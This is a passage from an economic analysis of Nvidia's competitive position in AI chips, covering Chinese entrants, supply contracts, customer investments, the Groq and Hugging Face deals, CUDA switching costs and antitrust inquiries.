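Part of this entry looks like what the textbook predicts, because private investors have followed the profits. They valued Cambricon at 586 billion yuan (almost $90 billion) in October 2026, more than 100 times its expected profit for the year, and MetaX went public in Shanghai about five years after its founding.

Cambricon took nine years to earn an annual profit, and it lost 2.6 billion yuan from 2022 to 2024. Its revenue then grew 5.5-fold in the year that sales of Nvidia's H20 stopped. Demand for AI computing was also booming, so export controls don't explain all of that growth, but high margins elsewhere had not been enough to make the company viable.

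Direct subsidies account for little of Cambricon's profit now. The government grants it lists separately in its accounts, which exclude those tied to its normal business, came to 123 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, about 3% of net profit. State support mostly takes other forms. A state-owned company holds 15.6% of Cambricon's shares, the approved list steers public buyers towards it, and import approvals limit the alternatives that private buyers can get. In an open market, an entrant would have to persuade customers to give up a better chip.

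The comparison is biased the other way on supply. Google, Amazon and AMD can buy TSMC's processors and Korean memory, while Chinese designers depend on a foundry with a 20% yield. The pace of change in China therefore probably overstates how quickly buyers in an open market would switch suppliers, and understates how quickly entrants with access to good factories could increase output.

We also can't learn from China how far Nvidia would cut its prices to keep customers, because Nvidia could not make the sales at any price. If the market reopened, the effect on the entrants' margins would depend on which chips Nvidia could sell. If a Cambricon card does a third of the work of an H100, buyers pay about $23,000 per H100 equivalent, slightly less than the $25,000 price of an H200. Freer imports of the H200 would then put little pressure on Cambricon's price.

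Competition from Blackwell, however, would cut Cambricon's gross margin from 55% to about 31%, because at $15,000 per H100 equivalent, Cambricon's card would be worth $5,000. Cambricon spent 13% of its revenue on research in the first nine months of 2026 and would spend about 20% at the lower price, so it could survive, but smaller designers might not. This estimate of the margin assumes that the card does a third of the work of an H100. If it does half, it already costs about as much as Blackwell per unit of computing, and Cambricon could keep nearly all of its margin.

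## How incumbents defend their margins

Outside China, Nvidia is free to cut its prices to keep customers, but there is little sign of this in its margin. Instead, it has spent heavily on supply contracts, faster chip releases, complete systems, investments in customers and guarantees for them, and other firms' technology. Most of this spending also helps Nvidia deliver more computing sooner, so people disagree about whether its purpose is to keep competitors out.

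### Supply contracts

Nvidia promises to pay for suppliers' future output, which gives it priority for parts that every accelerator designer needs. These supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, mainly for memory, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. They reached $390 billion by October, according to secwatch.observer. The commitments effectively deny rivals enough capacity at TSMC and other contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*.

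Nvidia doesn't seem to be ordering more than it can use, as a company would if it bought parts only to keep them from rivals. In July, it had $179 billion of commitments due by January 2028. Its forecasts imply that the goods it sells over the same 18 months will cost it about $270 billion, so it had contracted for roughly two-thirds of that. During a shortage, though, its orders leave less memory for rivals whatever its motive.

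The contracts are a bigger problem for existing rivals than for new ones. AMD, Google and Amazon need the memory now, whereas an entrant that starts designing a chip in January 2027 would install its first systems in mid-2029 at the earliest. Most of the July contracts will have ended by then, since only $12 billion of the total fell due after January 2029. Newer contracts may last longer, since Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in November that its supply agreements extend through the end of the decade.

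Some agreements create capacity as well as reserving it. Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of the boards that connect packaged chips to the rest of a system, plans to expand its capacity dedicated to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Nvidia expects production to start in the second half of 2027 and reach the full increase about a year later. Kinsus might not have planned this expansion without a guaranteed buyer, so the deal probably takes little capacity from other chip designers, though they get none of what it adds.

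Nvidia takes on risk to gain this advantage. If demand fell and it had to write off a tenth of the $390 billion in fiscal 2028, the charge would lower that year's gross margin by about five percentage points. Tom's Hardware reports that Jensen Huang had apparently begun to question whether the strategy was sustainable before he resigned as chief executive in November.

### A new generation every year

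Nvidia plans to follow Vera Rubin with Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Cloud companies put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time the first Blackwell systems took (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

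A rival's chip has to compete with whatever is on sale when it arrives. In the earlier example, a custom chip costs $20,000 and does 70% as much work as a $40,000 merchant chip. Suppose it arrives a year late, and the merchant chip on sale by then does 50% more work for the same price. The custom chip now does 47% as much work as the merchant chip, so each one replaces about $18,700 of spending on merchant chips. That is less than the $20,000 it costs, even before counting design.

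Frequent releases are expensive. Nvidia's quarterly operating expenses rose 57% in the year to October 2026, to $9.2 billion, and each complex launch has also temporarily lowered its gross margin. These costs are a smaller burden for Nvidia than for a rival with a twentieth of its sales. But Google and Amazon now also release chips at least once a year, so the schedule now holds back newcomers more than the two strongest entrants.

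### Whole systems

Nvidia also sells the processors, switches and cables around its accelerators, including NVLink, which connects the chips in a rack so they can work on one model together. This lets customers install a working system quickly. *The Wrong Nvidia Moat*, an April 2026 essay in the newsletter ARPU, argues that this speed is a stronger advantage than Nvidia's software, because buyers are in a hurry and a rival with a good chip still has to supply or find everything else. In exchange, Nvidia accepts a lower percentage margin on the parts it buys from other companies.

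Selling many products together would restrict competition more directly if Nvidia gave discounts for loyalty. Suppose a buyer needs 100 accelerators at $40,000 each, and a rival can supply only 20. If Nvidia offered 5% off for buying all 100 from it, the buyer would pay $3.8 million. Buying 80 at full price would cost $3.2 million, leaving $600,000 for the other 20, or $30,000 each. The rival would therefore have to charge 25% less than Nvidia's list price to match a 5% discount. Intel faced similar accusations over its terms for PC makers. Regulators have asked whether Nvidia does something similar, but bulk discounts are also a normal business practice.

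### Money for customers

Nvidia's largest customers design their own chips, so it has an interest in creating other large customers. In *Nvidia looked invincible. Now it's showing cracks* (Tully, 2025), a source who works on AI infrastructure says Nvidia is afraid of losing its bargaining power and margins, as makers of ordinary processors did. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global Securities, told Tully that "Nvidia is buying demand".

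An incumbent can offer one customer better terms, without cutting the price for everyone, by investing in that customer. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages of $10 billion. In each stage, OpenAI would spend an estimated $30 billion on Nvidia's chips. If those chips cost Nvidia $7.5 billion to make, its gross margin is 75%. If its OpenAI shares became worthless, Nvidia would in effect have sold the chips for $20 billion, at a margin of 62.5%. If the shares kept their value, it would have given no discount at all.

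Nvidia's investments have grown since then. Tunguz (2026) counts $101 billion of equity in start-ups and neoclouds that buy its chips, about twice what Kress says it has invested in the leading AI developers alone. Nvidia also promises some neoclouds a minimum income on part of their capacity and takes a share of their revenue above that floor. Kress acknowledged in NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that some people would call its support for AI developers "circular financing". She argued that the developers have strong demand but lack the credit history to borrow against it, and that Nvidia could move the equipment to other customers. Finding those customers would be hardest in a slump, when Nvidia would also have to pay the neoclouds the income it had promised.

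These investments haven't stopped the largest AI developers from using other chips. OpenAI is making its own accelerator and reportedly plans to buy TPUs, and Anthropic uses TPUs and Trainium at very large scale. The investments seem to influence neoclouds more. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, used only Nvidia's chips as of late 2025, when Nvidia owned over 6% of the company and had agreed to buy any capacity it couldn't sell, up to $6.3 billion.

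One arrangement explicitly excludes rivals. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations for a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years. With limited exceptions, the 4.25-gigawatt site will host only Nvidia's equipment. Nvidia expects $150–200 billion in revenue from each generation of chips installed there. At a 72.5% margin, that is $109–145 billion of gross profit, enough to cover the full guarantee. If Nvidia had a one-in-ten chance of losing the full amount, the guarantee's expected cost would be about the same as a 5–7% discount on the first generation of chips.

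### Groq and Hugging Face

In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the technology of the chip start-up Groq and hired its founder and other senior staff. CNBC put the price at $20 billion, about 40 times the revenue that Groq had told investors to expect that year. The licence is non-exclusive and Groq still exists, so the deal did not formally remove a competitor, but Groq lost most of the people who could have developed its next chips.

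Nvidia turned Groq's technology into a product after the deal, whereas companies sometimes buy a small rival to shelve its product. Nvidia's first rack of Groq-based chips was in full production by August 2026, and Nvidia reported that the rack produced nearly four times as many tokens per second as the next best alternative on one benchmark. It expected to start shipping the rack in volume to early adopters by late October, about ten months after the deal. Customers gain a faster product, but they have to buy it from Nvidia. The deal cost less than a month of Nvidia's current operating profit, so the company could afford many more like it if regulators allowed them.

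Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open AI models. Hugging Face publishes software that helps run those models on AMD's, Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. If Nvidia neglected the support for rival chips, switching to them would become harder. Much of the code is open, so rivals could maintain their own versions, but they would lose a neutral place to distribute them. Hugging Face could also lose value under Nvidia if developers stopped trusting it to be neutral and left.

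### CUDA and the cost of leaving it

CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, is a set of tools for programming its chips. It includes an extension of the C++ language, a compiler, and libraries of fast routines, called kernels, for operations such as multiplying large matrices. Few AI researchers write CUDA code themselves. Most use PyTorch, a free framework that calls the right kernels for the chip it runs on, so a simple model may run on an AMD chip with almost no changes.

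Running an AI model fast and reliably on a rival's chip is hard. Engineers may have to rewrite custom kernels, change how thousands of chips exchange data, and check that the model still gives the same answers. Developers also choose CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, because it runs almost everywhere. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has said that the number of CUDA chips in use matters more to developers than the code.

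The cost of switching away from Nvidia is largely fixed, so switching pays off for big buyers first. Suppose a move takes 40 engineers a year at $500,000 each, or $20 million, and the new chips cut computing costs by 30%. The buyer would have to spend about $67 million on computing to break even. A start-up that spends $5 million would lose money by switching, while a developer that spends $10 billion would save $3 billion. ARPU makes the same point with real companies. OpenAI built its own language for writing kernels, called Triton, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek bypassed standard CUDA in places to get more speed from its chips. These companies can afford to do without CUDA, but most of Nvidia's smaller customers can't.

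### Moving a workload in practice

Moving some training work from Nvidia's chips to AMD's has been easy for years. In June 2023 MosaicML, a company that helped others train models, ran its unmodified training code on AMD's MI250 and got about 80% of the speed of Nvidia's A100 in a test on modest models. But in 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis spent five months comparing AMD's MI300X with Nvidia's H100 for training, and found that Nvidia's chips worked as delivered while AMD's needed repeated bug fixes and special software builds from AMD's engineers.

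According to the Financial Times in August 2025, DeepSeek tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a successful run, even with a team of Huawei engineers helping at its office. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. Training is harder to move to another company's chips because thousands of chips must work together for weeks.

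A company that has switched to another chip still has to spend engineering time on it. In August 2025 a configuration error on Anthropic's TPU servers made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and Anthropic took eight days to reverse it. Companies rarely publish how many people such work takes, so the 40 engineers in the example above are an assumption.

AI coding tools are reducing the cost of writing kernels. In early 2025 the best models beat PyTorch's standard kernels on less than a fifth of the tasks in KernelBench, a Stanford test. *CUDA Agent*, a 2026 paper by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports a system that beat PyTorch's compiler on at least 92% of tasks at every level of difficulty. Those kernels were for Nvidia's chips, though, so the same tools can improve Nvidia's software too. In January 2026 a developer reported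 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had converted one program from CUDA to ROCm, AMD's equivalent, in about 30 minutes. That program runs on a single chip, so it is much easier to move than a large training run.

If these tools cut the cost of a move from $20 million to $5 million, the computing budget at which a move pays off would fall from $67 million to $17 million. CUDA would then lose most of its hold on small and medium-sized customers, where that hold has been strongest. Testing at scale would still take time, because a program can run without errors and still train a worse model.

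### Competition inquiries

Authorities in the United States, the European Union, France and China have all examined Nvidia. By the end of 2025, only China's had announced a finding that Nvidia broke competition law, and that finding was preliminary.

| Authority | Allegation or concern | Outcome by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Justice | According to press reports in 2024, that Nvidia makes switching hard and penalises buyers who also use rivals' chips | No lawsuit and no finding. Nvidia denied a report that it had received a subpoena |
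| European Commission | According to press reports in 2024, that Nvidia may tie its products together | No formal case. The Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of the software firm Run:ai without conditions in December 2024 |
| French competition authority | Dependence on CUDA, and investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave | Searched offices in September 2023. Reuters reported in July 2024 that it was preparing charges, but it had announced none |
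| China's market regulator | That Nvidia broke the conditions on its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of network equipment | Preliminary finding of a violation in September 2025 |

The Chinese finding is weak evidence about Nvidia's conduct because it came during a trade dispute over chips, and the White House announced in November 2025 that China would end its investigations of American chip companies. The European approval is evidence only about Run:ai, not about how Nvidia sells its chips.

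Fines would probably not change Nvidia's behaviour much. European and French law cap them at 10% of worldwide revenue, or $21.6 billion on Nvidia's fiscal 2026 sales. Nvidia now earns that much operating profit in less than a month. An order to end exclusive terms or a blocked purchase would matter more. In December 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, which designs the processor technology that many of Nvidia's rivals use, and Nvidia dropped the deal two months later.

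### Deterrence or planning

Critics see a pattern in how Nvidia reserves the scarce parts that rivals need, funds customers who then buy its chips, and takes over the technology of a promising challenger. Each step may be legal and sensible by itself, but together they make entry slower and more expensive. Nvidia has no spare capacity to threaten rivals with, but buying up inputs can still hold them back.

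The opposing view is that a company growing this quickly has to plan years ahead. Memory makers won't build plants without firm orders, and lenders won't finance young AI companies without guarantees. The International Center for Law & Economics describes high profits in chip manufacturing as temporary, with some coming from scarcity and some rewarding companies that solved a hard problem first. It warns that second-guessing long-term contracts would discourage risky investment. Nvidia owns no chip factories, but its $390 billion of commitments expose it to much of the same risk.

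A useful test of each practice is whether it would be profitable even if Nvidia had no rivals. The supply contracts pass, since Nvidia could sell everything it can make. So do most of the yearly releases, because better chips give existing customers a reason to buy again. The Groq deal partly passes because it produced a new product, but a licence could have done that without Nvidia hiring the founder. The exclusive terms in Ohio don't pass. Nvidia can fairly argue that it deserves the site's business in return for its guarantee, as a car maker's loans pay only for its own cars, but the 20-year lease will last far longer than the present shortage. If a better accelerator appears in 2032, OpenAI may not be able to install it there.
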